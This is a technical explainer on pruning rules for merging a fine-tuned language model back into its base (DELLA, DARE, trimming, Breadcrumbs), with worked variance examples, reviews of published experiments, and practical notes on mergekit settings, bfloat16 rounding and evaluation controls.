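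*DPPA* uses different rescaling factors for changes of different sizes. The researchers first searched for the best factor for the largest tenth of the changes, then for the next largest group, and so on. They also varied the drop rate between layers. With 90 percent of the changes dropped, the two steps together raised the share of the score that remained from 53.4 to 86.9 percent in mathematics and from 54.7 to 92.1 percent in finance. Varying the drop rate alone gave only 55.0 and 62.1 percent, so most of the improvement came from the rescaling. The researchers judged the factors by performance in each model's own subject, so these results show how well the method keeps the target gain, but not whether it recovers general abilities.

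### How DELLA sets the drop probabilities

Deep, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *DELLA-Merging*, combine random dropping with a preference for large changes. Their rule works on one row of a weight matrix at a time, meaning all the weights that feed one output. For a row of n entries:

1. Rank the entries by absolute value, from r = 0 for the largest to r = n − 1 for the smallest.
2. Give entry j the drop probability pⱼ = p − ε/2 + (ε/n) × rⱼ.
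3. Drop each entry with its own probability.
4. Divide each surviving entry by its own keep probability, 1 − pⱼ.

Here p is the intended average drop rate and ε is the spread in drop probability between the largest and smallest entries. The exact average over a row of n entries is p − ε/(2n), which is practically p when n is in the thousands. The spread must be small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1, so at p = 0.9, ε cannot exceed 0.2.

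DELLA divides each kept entry by that entry's keep probability, which preserves its average value, as in DARE. Because these factors differ between entries, no single λ can cancel them all.

DARE is the special case ε = 0, where every entry has the same drop probability. Trimming is also a special case if the formula in step 2 is replaced with a drop probability of 0 for the largest k percent of entries and 1 for the rest. The kept entries are then divided by 1, so trimming does not rescale them. Trimming is biased because an entry with a drop probability of 1 never survives, so rescaling cannot preserve its average.

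For a row with changes of 4, 2, 1 and 1, setting p = 0.5 and ε = 0.4 gives drop probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Their average is 0.45 rather than 0.5 because the row is so short. The noise in each entry has variance pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ) × δⱼ².

| Change | Drop probability | Value if kept | Variance with DELLA | Variance with DARE at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 5.71 | 6.86 | 13.09 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 3.27 |
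| 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Total | | | 12.0 | 18.0 |

DELLA has a third less variance than DARE here because dropping the largest change causes most of the noise, and DELLA is less likely to drop it. The two equal changes get different drop probabilities because one of them has to be ranked last.

The ranks also don't show how much larger one change is than the next. For a given average drop rate, the variance is lowest when each keep probability is proportional to the size of the change, up to a maximum of 1. In this row, those keep probabilities would be 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, and the total variance would fall to 7.3.

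With λ = 1, DELLA still moves the model further from its base than fine-tuning did. The squared length of the difference in this row rises from 22 to an average of 34.0, compared with 40.0 for DARE. λ must be below about 0.80 for the merged row to be closer to the base, on average, than the fine-tuned row is.

Trimming, DELLA and DARE also differ in how their errors add up across a wide layer. Suppose a layer has 1,000 copies of this row's four changes, all feeding one output with equal inputs. Fine-tuning then changes the output by 8,000 if all the changes have the same sign, but typically by only 148 if the signs are random.

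| Rule | Typical error, same sign | Typical error, random signs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the larger half | 2,000 (25%) | 45 (30%) |
| DELLA | 110 (1.4%) | 110 (74%) |
| DARE at 0.45 | 134 (1.7%) | 134 (90%) |

Trimming reproduces the fine-tune much less accurately than DELLA or DARE when the changes work together, but much more accurately when they don't. DELLA and DARE differ little in either case. These figures follow from the definitions of the rules. If changes mostly work together on the target task but not on unrelated text, as suggested earlier, DELLA should preserve the target gain better than trimming but disturb other behavior more. No experiment described in this section tested the prediction about unrelated text.

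### What the DELLA experiments measured

Deep and colleagues used three public models built on Llama 2 13B: WizardLM for following instructions, WizardMath for mathematics and a version of Code Alpaca for programming. They tested these skills with AlpacaEval, GSM8K and MBPP, respectively. Most of their experiments merged two or three of the models, but some pruned a single model and merged it back into its base.

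One of the single-model experiments gave these scores, with rescaling in both methods. The results table does not name the model or the test.

| Drop rate | DARE | DELLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 48.5 | 47.3 |
| 0.5 | 47.3 | 48.5 |
| 0.7 | 43.3 | 48.8 |
| 0.8 | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| 0.9 | 46.4 | 49.1 |

DELLA led by 2.7 points at a drop rate of 0.9, while DARE led at 0.3. Neither method's score falls steadily as the drop rate rises. DARE's rose by 3.1 points between 0.7 and 0.9, so chance could account for differences of a few points.

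Without rescaling, both methods scored close to zero at a drop rate of 0.9, which is unsurprising for a merge at roughly one-tenth strength.

Another experiment pruned WizardMath-13B at nine drop rates from 0.3 to 0.94. Since WizardMath's training included some reinforcement learning, this is the closest of these tests to merging a reinforcement-learning model back into its base. The averages over the nine drop rates were:

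| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| DELLA, ranking within rows | 64.1 |
| DELLA, ranking within layers | 63.0 |
| DARE | 62.8 |
| DELLA's probabilities assigned at random within rows | 61.8 |

The unpruned model scored 63.5 in the main experiments, so even drop rates above 0.9 did little harm on the target task. The last row is a control that uses the same drop probabilities but ignores the size of the changes. DELLA beat it by 2.3 points, which suggests that size helps to identify which changes matter. DELLA's lead over DARE was 1.3 points, and it scored higher than DARE at six of the nine drop rates. All the scores are close to multiples of 1/330, which suggests a test of about 330 questions. Each score would then have a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the lead over DARE could easily be due to chance.

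DELLA's best-known results come from merging several models. With sign election, which resolves conflicts between models, DELLA had the highest average score in three of four combinations and beat the next best method by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Its average lead was 1.2 points over DARE, 3.6 over trimming and 11.1 over merging without pruning.

Much of the 11.1-point lead has little to do with pruning. Without pruning, the merge of the instruction and code models scored zero on MBPP with sign election and 33.2 without it.

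Sign election has no effect when there is only one fine-tune, so the results without it are more relevant to merging back:

| Models merged | No pruning | DARE | Trimming | DELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions + mathematics | 69.5 | 68.9 | 68.9 | 70.2 |
| Instructions + code | 50.2 | 50.3 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Mathematics + code | 29.6 | 27.9 | 29.3 | 28.6 |
| All three | 39.3 | 49.4 | 51.2 | 58.0 |

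The unpruned figure for all three models is the average of the three test scores, because the paper's average of 40.1 does not match them. DELLA has a clear lead only when all three models are merged. In the three two-model merges, it scores 0.7 points higher than no pruning, the same, and 1.0 point lower. If its advantage comes mainly from reducing conflicts between models, there is little reason to expect it with a single fine-tune.

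The researchers tried five drop rates and several values of λ, and apparently chose the best settings using the same tests whose results they report. The best drop rate for the merges was 0.5 or 0.7. The average score for the merge of all three models fell from 57.5 at a drop rate of 0.5 to 42.1 at 0.9, although single models tolerated 0.9 well. Drop rates chosen for merging several models may therefore be a poor guide for merging one.

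GPT-4 graded both AlpacaEval and GSM8K. On GSM8K it graded the reasoning as well as the final answer, so the scores are not directly comparable with scores based only on the answer. The single-model tests measured only the skill each model was trained for, so they give no information about recovering general abilities.

Deep and colleagues also tried ranking each change by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input, measured on 128 examples. Ranking by size alone gave a higher average in all four combinations, by 1.0 to 2.9 points, even though the product should better estimate a change's effect on the layer's output.

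A later comparison shows how much λ can matter. Lee and colleagues merged a mathematics model and a code model, both built on Qwen2.5-7B, by averaging their differences from the base model and multiplying the average by λ. At λ = 0.5, the unpruned merge averaged 49.5 on six benchmarks, compared with 61.1 for TIES-Merging, 60.3 for DELLA and 68.0 for the base model. Lowering λ to 0.3 raised the unpruned merge to 63.4, above both pruned merges at 0.5. The pruned merges also improved, to 66.1 and 65.8, so pruning still helped at the same λ.

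Their version of DELLA also seems to have left out the rescaling. It kept about a fifth of each model's changes, and its update was 0.82 times as long as the plain average. Dividing the kept changes by their keep probabilities would have made the update longer than the plain average. An engineer should therefore check whether a merging tool's "DELLA" setting includes rescaling.

### When most changes are zero

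Both rules behave differently when training leaves most weights unchanged. In the coding agent described earlier, only 3.2 percent of the entries count as nonzero, so keeping the largest 20 percent removes none of the changes, and merging with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model.

DELLA does remove some of the changes, but each has nearly the same chance of being dropped. With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the drop probabilities in a row run from 0.40 for the largest entry to 0.60 for the smallest. The real changes are all at the top of the ranking, so their probabilities lie between 0.400 and 0.406. The entries with higher probabilities are all zeros. In effect, this is DARE with a drop rate of 0.40, and with λ = 1 it puts the merged model about 1.3 times as far from the base as the fine-tune is.

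The next table shows how this depends on the share of weights that changed, assuming the changes are spread evenly over the rows. The 54.3 percent figure is for the memory agent.

| Weights changed | Changes removed by keeping the largest 20% | DELLA's drop probabilities for the changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 0% | 0.400–0.406 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.40–0.44 | 0.42 |
| 54.3% | 63% | 0.40–0.51 | 0.45 |
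| 100% | 80% | 0.40–0.60 | 0.50 |

Real changes often cluster in certain rows. If training changed 40 percent of the weights in one row, keeping only the largest 20 percent of that row's differences would remove half of its changes, even if the same setting removed no changes from most other rows.

An engineer can avoid these problems by ranking only the nonzero entries, so that DELLA's probabilities cover their full range across the real changes. For trimming, the density has to be a fraction of the nonzero share. To keep the larger half of the coding agent's changes, for example, the density would be 0.016.

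## Removing both the largest and the smallest changes (Breadcrumbs)

Breadcrumbs drops the smallest entries of the weight difference, as trimming does, but it also drops the few largest. Davari and Belilovsky (2023) proposed it in *Model Breadcrumbs* for combining many fine-tunes, on the theory that extreme changes in one fine-tune disturb the others. TIES-Merging and DELLA are based on the opposite view, that the largest changes are most worth keeping.

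### The rule

The rule has two cutoffs, β and γ, and a scaling coefficient α that does the job of λ in the merging formula. For each layer:

1. Sort the entries of δ by absolute size.
2. Set the smallest β percent to zero, along with everything above the γ-th percentile.
3. Multiply the remaining entries by α.
4. Add the result to the base weights.

Davari and Belilovsky mostly used β = 90 and γ = 99, which drops the smallest 90 percent and the largest 1 percent of the changes and keeps the other 9 percent. The method does not rescale the changes it keeps. It also uses no randomness, so repeating the merge gives the same model.

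Here is an invented layer of ten weights, with changes in units of 0.0001. The merge drops the four smallest changes and the largest one.

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | +3 | −8 | +20 | +1 | −5 | +7 | −2 | +6 | −9 | +4 |
| After both cuts | 0 | −8 | 0 | 0 | −5 | +7 | 0 | +6 | −9 | 0 |
| With α = 0.5 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | +3.5 | 0 | +3 | −4.5 | 0 |

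Before scaling by α, the pruned difference is 61 percent as long as the original. Almost all of the shortening comes from dropping the change to weight 3. Dropping that change alone would leave 65 percent of the length, while dropping only the four smallest changes would leave 98 percent.

*Task Alignment* (2026) defines the cutoffs as fractions of the norm (length) of each layer's weight difference instead of as ranks. That definition would drop a different share of entries in each layer, so it is worth checking which one a merging tool uses.

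### What the experiments measured

Davari and Belilovsky fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image-classification tasks, including car models, textures, traffic signs and handwritten digits. They scored each merge by normalized accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy on a task divided by the accuracy of the model fine-tuned for that task. With all eight fine-tunes merged into the smallest CLIP model, the averages were:

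| Method | Average normalized accuracy |
|---|---|
| Breadcrumbs | 83.35% |
| Adding the differences without pruning | 77.66% |
| Fisher merging (averages weights by their estimated importance) | 75.11% |
| Adding randomly pruned differences | 74.00% |

On a larger CLIP model, with β = 85, Breadcrumbs reached 91.48 percent.

They also merged every possible subset of the eight fine-tunes and scored each merge on all eight tasks. Eight of those subsets contain a single fine-tune, which is merged back into its base and scored on its own task and seven it was not trained for. The paper reports that Breadcrumbs' lead over the unpruned merge grew with the number of fine-tunes, so the lead was smallest in the cases closest to merging a single model back into its base.

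A further experiment tested whether settings chosen on a few tasks still work as more tasks are added. On the smallest model, the best settings stayed the same from three tasks to eight, and on the largest they stayed the same from one task onwards. The researchers then split ImageNet into 200 tasks of five classes each, chose settings on the first ten, and added the rest without adjusting the settings again. Breadcrumbs performed much better than the unpruned merge throughout.

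Part of this stability probably comes from reduced overlap between the fine-tunes. The cosine similarity between most pairs of the eight vision differences was 0.03 to 0.05 before pruning and 0.01 to 0.02 after it. If 200 differences of equal length had a similarity of 0.04 with one another, their sum would be about 42 times as long as one of them. At a similarity of 0.01, it would be about 24 times as long, so a scaling coefficient chosen for ten tasks would overshoot less. Reducing overlap doesn't help when there is only one difference to add.

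For a single fine-tune, Breadcrumbs has three settings, while plain scaling has one. Ruan and colleagues say Breadcrumbs needs less tuning than earlier methods, which may be true for an engineer who keeps adding models.

For the language experiments, Davari and Belilovsky fine-tuned T5-base, a small text model, on four tasks from the GLUE benchmark. They then added the weight differences of six public fine-tunes for other tasks, such as summarizing news or answering questions, to see whether this would improve performance on the original task. The scores are averages over 20 runs, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.7 points.

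| Model | MRPC (paraphrase) | RTE (inference) | CoLA (grammar) | SST-2 (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 87.9 | 76.2 | 51.6 | 93.3 |
| With six unpruned differences added | 88.6 | 76.4 | 52.1 | 93.5 |
| With six Breadcrumbs differences added | 90.0 | 77.5 | 53.2 | 94.4 |

The gains on the target task are modest but consistent. The experiment did not measure whether the fine-tuned models had lost any general ability.

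### Three premises

The case for Breadcrumbs is that large outliers harm other abilities, that small changes are noise, and that the changes in between carry the skill. *Merge and Conquer* (2026), which applied the rule to language models, describes the mid-range changes as the most informative. The main evidence is an experiment in which Davari and Belilovsky merged the eight vision models with one cut, both cuts or neither, searching for the best settings each time:

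| Changes dropped | Best average normalized accuracy |
|---|---|
| Smallest and largest | 83.35% |
| Smallest only | 81.31% |
| None | 77.66% |
| Largest only | 75.35% |

Dropping the largest changes raised the score by 2.0 points when the smallest had also been dropped, but lowered it by 2.3 points when the smallest were kept, so the largest changes don't seem to be simply harmful. The cutoff was chosen by searching for the best score, so the loss suggests that even a mild cut removed something useful. Any harm from the largest changes here is interference between eight fine-tunes, which is a different problem from one fine-tune damaging its base model's abilities.

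The "middle" changes that Breadcrumbs keeps are still relatively large. With β = 90 and γ = 99, each one is larger than 90 percent of the changes in its layer. Trimming to the largest 10 percent of each layer would keep the same changes plus the top 1 percent, so at these settings the two rules differ on about one entry in a hundred.

That entry can matter because the largest 1 percent of changes in a layer make up about 8 percent of the squared length if the changes follow a bell curve, and more if the outliers are more extreme.

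Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, ran a closer test of what large changes do in a single model. They trained Llama3-8B by SFT on one task at a time, then merged each fine-tune back into the base model, keeping only the largest 10 percent of its changes. They measured general ability as the average score on four tests, which covered broad knowledge in English and Chinese, mathematics and programming.

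| Training task | Version | Target score | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Base | 81.9 | 62.0 |
| | Fine-tuned | 89.0 | 14.0 |
| | Largest 10% kept | 90.1 | 46.5 |
| WikiQA (question answering) | Base | 91.3 | 62.0 |
| | Fine-tuned | 96.6 | 12.4 |
| | Largest 10% kept | 96.4 | 12.9 |
| Winogrande (filling in a missing word) | Base | 51.9 | 62.0 |
| | Fine-tuned | 82.0 | 17.1 |
| | Largest 10% kept | 82.8 | 57.7 |

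The largest tenth of the changes accounted for essentially all of the target gain in all three models. On WikiQA, it also accounted for nearly all the damage. These results fit both the idea that large changes are harmful and the opposing view that they matter most for the skill. Huang and colleagues did not drop the top 1 percent separately, so their results don't show where within the largest tenth the damage lies.

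Their figures also need some caution, because the general score for WikiQA with the same rule and drop rate is 12.9 in this table but 62.1 in another table in the same paper.

They argue that what matters for forgetting is the size of a change relative to the base weight, and they rank each entry by

|δⱼ| × (1 − m / |bⱼ|)

where m is the average absolute base weight in the matrix. The score is negative for any base weight smaller than average, so the rule strongly favors changes to large base weights. Keeping the top 10 percent by this score gave general scores of 62.4, 62.9 and 61.8 on the three tasks, with target scores of 89.7, 96.4 and 82.4. That is a much better trade-off than keeping the largest changes, although the pruned differences were also shorter, which may explain part of it.

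If Huang and colleagues are right, Breadcrumbs may cut the wrong outliers from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Because of bfloat16 rounding, the largest stored changes tend to be on large base weights, and Huang and colleagues consider those changes the least harmful for their size.

The evidence that small changes are noise is mixed too. Dropping only the smallest changes improved the merge of eight vision models by 3.7 points, but the gain may have come from less interference between the models. In the single-model tests of *DPPA*, discarding the smallest 80 percent of changes lowered a mathematics model's score by a fifth.

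*Decouple before Integration* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) merged an SFT model with an RLVR model, keeping the largest 30 percent of each weight difference and rescaling the result to the difference's original length. Without pruning, the average score on six mathematics tests fell only from 49.3 to 49.1. With both scaling coefficients fixed at 1, pruning raised the average by 0.9 points. In that merge, the small changes were neither important nor very harmful, and choosing the coefficients well mattered more than pruning.

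### Layer by layer or across the whole model

Breadcrumbs ranks changes within each layer. According to Davari and Belilovsky, TIES-Merging ranks them across the whole model, which tends to concentrate the pruning in the early layers.

Suppose a model has two layers of 1,000 weights each. The changes in layer A are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and those in layer B between 0 and 1. The merge drops the smallest 50 percent and the largest 10 percent of the changes.

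| Ranking | Changes kept in layer A | Changes kept in layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Within each layer | 400 | 400 |
| Across the whole model | 709 | 91 |

Ranking changes across the whole model selects all the outliers from layer A and resets most of layer B to its base weights. This is reasonable if a change of a given size has the same effect in every layer, but layers differ in the size of their weights and inputs. Ranking within each layer prevents a layer from losing most of its changes just because they are small. However, it also removes the same share of changes from every layer, even if one layer holds most of the skill.

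Davari and Belilovsky report that Breadcrumbs beat TIES-Merging at every number of vision tasks they tested. Besides ranking changes within each layer, Breadcrumbs removes the largest changes and omits TIES-Merging's sign election, so the comparison does not show that ranking within layers was responsible.

Luo and colleagues isolated the question better. They gave each weight matrix its own density, based on the ratio of its median change to its 95th-percentile change, so that matrices with a few dominant changes lost more entries. In four tests on image and text models, this scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher than a uniform density that kept the same total number of entries. However, the adaptive version also used 32 validation examples per task to adjust the densities, and all four tests merged several models.

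### Matching the shortening with plain scaling

Breadcrumbs is attractive for recovering general ability because, like trimming, it shortens the weight difference as long as α is at most 1. For a given number of dropped entries, dropping the largest changes shortens it the most.

Multiplying the whole weight difference by a factor below one also shrinks it, and this may be enough on its own. *DisTaC* (2025) scaled the weight differences of image models fine-tuned on eight separate tasks. Shrinking a difference left accuracy on its own task largely unchanged and sometimes raised it slightly, while enlarging it reduced accuracy quickly. So if a Breadcrumbs merge keeps the target gain and recovers general ability, the smaller difference alone may explain the result, regardless of which entries were removed.

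The length of the weight difference can also distort comparisons between pruning rules. In *CABS* (2025), magnitude pruning performed about as well as DARE once the researchers rescaled the kept changes. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that TIES-Merging lost accuracy as larger values of λ made the merged difference longer.

The matching control is a plain merge with

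λ = α × (length after pruning / length before pruning)

In the ten-weight example with α = 1, this gives λ = 0.61. For changes that follow a bell curve, the usual cutoffs of 90 and 99 give λ = 0.60. Shenfeld and colleagues found that length is a poor guide to forgetting, so this control only supplements the comparison at equal target gain.

The ten-weight example shows when Breadcrumbs outperforms the alternatives. Suppose, in line with the earlier argument about curved losses, that each change adds to the target gain in proportion to its size but does damage in proportion to the square of its size.

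| Changes dropped | Gain kept | Damage left | Damage left by plain scaling with the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest only | 69% | 42% | 48% |
| Four smallest only | 85% | 96% | 72% |
| Both | 54% | 37% | 29% |

Dropping only the outlier works better than plain scaling, because a very large change does a lot of damage relative to the gain it brings. Small changes do the least damage relative to their gain, so dropping them as well makes Breadcrumbs worse than plain scaling. Unless the small changes are noise, dropping them offsets the benefit of dropping the outlier. If the four smallest changes contributed nothing to the gain, Breadcrumbs would keep 64 percent of the gain with 37 percent of the damage, slightly less than the 40 percent of the damage left by plain scaling.

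On the opposing view, training moved the most important weights furthest, so each change adds to the gain in proportion to its square. Breadcrumbs would then keep only 37 percent of the gain and leave 37 percent of the damage, while plain scaling could keep the same gain with 14 percent of the damage.

Under the original assumptions, shrinking outliers would be better than removing them. Capping every change at about 0.0004 would keep 54 percent of the gain and 20 percent of the damage.

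### When most changes are zero

In the coding agent from *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, reinforcement learning changed 3.2 percent of the weights by more than the tolerance. If the other weight differences are exactly zero and the changes are spread evenly over the layers, cutting the smallest 90 percent of the differences removes only zeros, while cutting the largest 1 percent removes about 31 percent (1 / 3.2) of the real changes.

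The next table applies the same cutoffs to the three agents and to a dense difference.

| Weights changed | Real changes lost to the top cut | Real changes lost to the bottom cut | Real changes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% (coding) | 31% | 0% | 69% |
| 46.2% (tool use) | 2% | 78% | 19% |
| 54.3% (memory) | 2% | 82% | 17% |
| 100% | 1% | 90% | 9% |

Breadcrumbs is meant to remove a few outliers and a lot of noise, but for the coding agent it removes no noise and almost a third of the real changes, starting with the largest. If the real changes follow a bell curve, the removed ones account for 80 percent of the squared length, and the pruned difference is only 45 percent as long as the original. General ability may well improve after such a merge, but the fair comparison would be with plain scaling at λ = 0.45, which shortens the difference by the same amount.

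If training changed fewer than 1 percent of the weights in a layer, the top cut removes all of those changes and restores the layer's base weights. Rounding to bfloat16 can also give thousands of changes exactly the same size, because weights of similar size move in equal steps. If the cutoff falls among these equal changes, which ones are dropped depends on how the software orders ties.

As with trimming, the fix is to rank only the nonzero entries. With a tool that counts every entry, an engineer would have to set β = 99.68 and γ = 99.968 to drop the smallest 90 percent and the largest 1 percent of the coding agent's nonzero changes.

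## Carrying out a merge and measuring what it keeps

A merge takes minutes, and the mistakes that spoil one rarely cause an error message. The merged model can still run and give plausible answers when the weight differences were taken from the wrong base, one setting cancels another, or saving the model rounds away the changes.

### From two checkpoints to one

For a single fine-tune, the steps are:

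1. Find the checkpoint that reinforcement learning started from.
2. Load both models as 32-bit numbers and subtract.
3. Apply the pruning rule to the difference.
4. Multiply the result by λ.
5. Add it to the base weights.
6. Save the merged weights, together with the tokenizer and prompt format of the fine-tune.
7. Test the base, the fine-tune and the merged model on the same questions.

If it is unclear which checkpoint the training started from, an engineer can subtract each candidate from the fine-tuned model. The right one usually gives the smallest overall difference, and after reinforcement learning it often gives many exact zeros. Many weight changes above 0.002 suggest the wrong base, since *Language Models are Super Mario* found that even supervised fine-tuning typically changes weights by no more than that.

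Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights is usually exact in bfloat16, because the format can store the difference between two nearby numbers. The later steps need 32-bit numbers, because adding 0.3 times a difference to a base weight seldom gives a value that 16 bits can store exactly.

The choice of tokenizer matters when training added new tokens, such as markers around the model's reasoning. According to an older manual for Arcee AI's *mergekit*, an open-source merging library, if no tokenizer is set, the library copies the base model's tokenizer and cuts the token matrices to the smallest size among the models, which would delete the new tokens. In the current version, an engineer can name the fine-tune as the source of the tokenizer. The library then uses the fine-tune's values for any tokens the base model lacks. The difference between the two models is therefore zero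 for those tokens, and the merged model keeps their values in full.

### The settings in mergekit

Arcee AI's *mergekit* implements plain scaling, TIES-Merging, DARE, DELLA and Breadcrumbs, and can run without a graphics card. Its table of methods asks for at least two models for each of these, but the base counts as one of them, so a fine-tune and its base are enough. The engineer writes the merge as a short text file. This one applies DELLA without sign election to a single fine-tune:

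```yaml
merge_method: della_linear
base_model: checkpoint-before-rl
models:
  - model: checkpoint-after-rl
    parameters:
      weight: 1.0
      density: 0.5
      epsilon: 0.1
parameters:
  lambda: 0.3
  normalize: false
  rescale: true
dtype: float32
```

*mergekitty*, a community fork of the library, documents most of these settings. Several differ from the quantities with the same names in the papers.

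| Setting | Meaning in the library | In the papers |
|---|---|---|
| `density` | Fraction of the differences to keep | 1 minus the drop rate |
| `epsilon` (DELLA) | Half the spread in probabilities: density ± epsilon | The whole spread: p ± ε/2 |
| `gamma` (Breadcrumbs) | Fraction of the largest differences to remove, such as 0.01 | A percentile, such as 99 |
| `weight` | Multiplies one model's difference | λ, if there is only one model |
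| `lambda` | Multiplies the combined difference | λ |
| `normalize` | Divides by the sum of the weights | Absent from plain task arithmetic |
| `rescale` | Enlarges the kept differences | Part of DARE and DELLA |

At a density of 0.5, an engineer who copies ε = 0.4 from the DELLA paper would get probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 instead of 0.3 to 0.7. These must be keep probabilities, because they are centered on the density, although the fork's documentation calls them drop probabilities.

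For Breadcrumbs, the fork suggests a density of 0.9 and a gamma of 0.01, which removes the largest 1 percent of the differences and the smallest 9 percent. Davari and Belilovsky usually removed the smallest 90 percent, so the suggested merge keeps ten times as many entries. Reproducing their setting would require a density of 0.09.

Normalization is the most dangerous setting for a single fine-tune. The older manual describes it as the default for weighted averages and lists the same parameters for task arithmetic. With one model and a weight of 0.3, it gives

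0.3 × δ / 0.3 = δ

so the weight has no effect and the merge has full strength. Since defaults can vary between methods and versions, it is safest to turn normalization off explicitly. `lambda` still works when normalization is on, because the library applies it to the combined difference.

Leach's public settings file, *MagnumChronos / mergekit_config.yml*, uses DELLA to merge one 12-billion-parameter model into another, with normalization off and rescaling on. The merge weights run from 0.4 to 0.6 across the layers and are multiplied by a `lambda` of 0.85, so the effective λ runs from 0.34 to 0.51. The file also sets a density and weights for the base model, but these have no effect.

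Settings for merging several models can be a poor starting point for merging just one. The example command that Deep and colleagues published with DELLA merges three models with a drop rate of 0.3, a spread of 0.14 and λ = 1.1. For a single fine-tune in which most weight changes are nonzero, these settings would put the merged model roughly 1.3 times as far from the base as the fine-tune is.

Defaults vary between tools. The merging tool in PaddlePaddle, a machine-learning framework, rescales by default and does not normalize. It also offers rescaling for trimming, where scaling all the remaining weight differences by the same density-based factor does harm.

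Switches in merging code may not work, so they are also worth checking. In the forum post *DARE random pruning bug*, a user compared the DARE code in PEFT, a Hugging Face library, with the original and suspected that PEFT had reversed the random mask and divided by the wrong number. Neither is an error, because PEFT's mask marks the entries to keep and its density is already 1 minus the drop rate. But the quoted code never stores the result of dividing the kept entries by the density, so its rescaling does nothing.

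An engineer can detect such a fault by measuring the length of the merged difference before saving it. At a density of 0.1 and λ = 1, DARE should make the difference about 3.2 times as long as the original. Without rescaling, it would be about 0.32 times as long.

### Rounding on saving

As explained earlier, saving a plain merge in bfloat16 erases every one-step change if λ is below one half. With λ = 0.3, larger changes survive, but not always at the intended strength:

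| Change in training (steps) | After scaling by 0.3 | After saving | Actual λ for this weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3 | 0.30 |

In a hypothetical set of 100 changed weights of similar size, 60 moved by one step, 25 by two and 15 by four. Together they moved 170 steps, so a merge with λ = 0.3 should keep 51. The saved file keeps only 40, one in each of the 40 weights that moved furthest. The other 60 weights return to their base values, so scaling alone has silently pruned 60 percent of the changes.

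This can spoil a comparison between plain scaling and pruning, because rounding to bfloat16 makes both merges prune. Merging, saving and testing in 32-bit numbers avoids the problem, but the 16-bit file is then a separate model that needs its own test. If the final file must be in 16 bits, another option is stochastic rounding, which rounds a change of 0.3 steps up with probability 0.3 and down otherwise, so the average change stays correct. For weights that the fine-tune changed by one step, this is the same as random dropping.

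Counting the weights that differ from the base before and after saving shows how much the format has removed.

### Two measures of a merge

Two fractions describe what a merge achieved. On the target task,

gain kept = (merged − base) / (fine-tuned − base)

and on a general test where the fine-tune got worse,

ability regained = (merged − fine-tuned) / (base − fine-tuned)

Both are 100 percent for a perfect merge. The fine-tune itself scores 100 percent on the first and 0 on the second, and the base scores the reverse. Here is an invented plain merge with λ = 0.5:

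| Test | Base | Fine-tuned | Merged | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (target) | 40.0 | 70.0 | 62.0 | Gain kept: 73% |
| Instruction following | 80.0 | 70.0 | 77.5 | Ability regained: 75% |
| Broad knowledge | 65.0 | 64.5 | 65.2 | Ability regained: 140% |

The 140 percent is meaningless. If exactly one of two models is right on a fifth of 1,000 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Dividing that by the 10 points lost in instruction following gives a tolerable uncertainty of 14 percentage points, but dividing it by the half point lost in broad knowledge gives 280. The loss itself is also uncertain, and a second set of questions might show a gain instead. Unless the loss is several times its standard error, the raw scores are more informative than the fraction.

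Averaging the fractions would leave the same problem in the summary. The fractions for the two general tests here average 108 percent, but adding up the points first gives 8.2 points regained out of 10.5 lost, or 78 percent.

The second measure also misleads on tests where the fine-tune scored higher than the base model. In the run by Phan and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the score on VizWiz. A merge that scored halfway between the two models would have "regained" 50 percent by the formula, even though it lost half of the improvement.

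Answer format can distort either measure, because a merge that only restores a readable format will seem to restore knowledge. Reading a sample of the failed answers is a quick way to check for this.

### Controls that isolate pruning

Suppose an engineer trims the same invented fine-tune, keeps λ at 1, and gets a difference 0.6 times as long as the original. Three plain merges help to interpret the result:

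| Merge | λ | Distance from base (fine-tune = 1) | Mathematics | Instruction following | Gain kept | Ability regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed | 1 | 0.60 | 61.0 | 78.0 | 70% | 80% |
| Plain, same λ | 1 | 1.00 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 100% | 0% |
| Plain, same distance | 0.60 | 0.60 | 64.0 | 76.5 | 80% | 65% |
| Plain, same gain | 0.45 | 0.45 | 61.0 | 78.0 | 70% | 80% |

A plain merge with λ lowered to 0.45 does exactly as well as trimming, without any pruning (last row). Trimming looks like a success only when compared with the plain merge at the same λ, which is just the fine-tune. Compared with the plain merge at the same distance, trimming regains more ability but keeps less of the gain, so that comparison doesn't show which is better.

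For DARE, the first two controls are far apart in the other direction. With a drop rate of 0.9 and λ = 0.3, the merged model is 0.95 times as far from the base as the fine-tune is, so the plain merges to compare it with are those at λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.95. If DARE does worse than the plain merge at λ = 0.3, the added distance from the base may be the reason, and the merge at λ = 0.95 helps to check this.

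To tell whether choosing entries by size kept the right ones, the engineer needs a baseline for comparison. This can be a second merge that keeps the same number of nonzero entries, chosen at random and scaled to the same distance from the base model.

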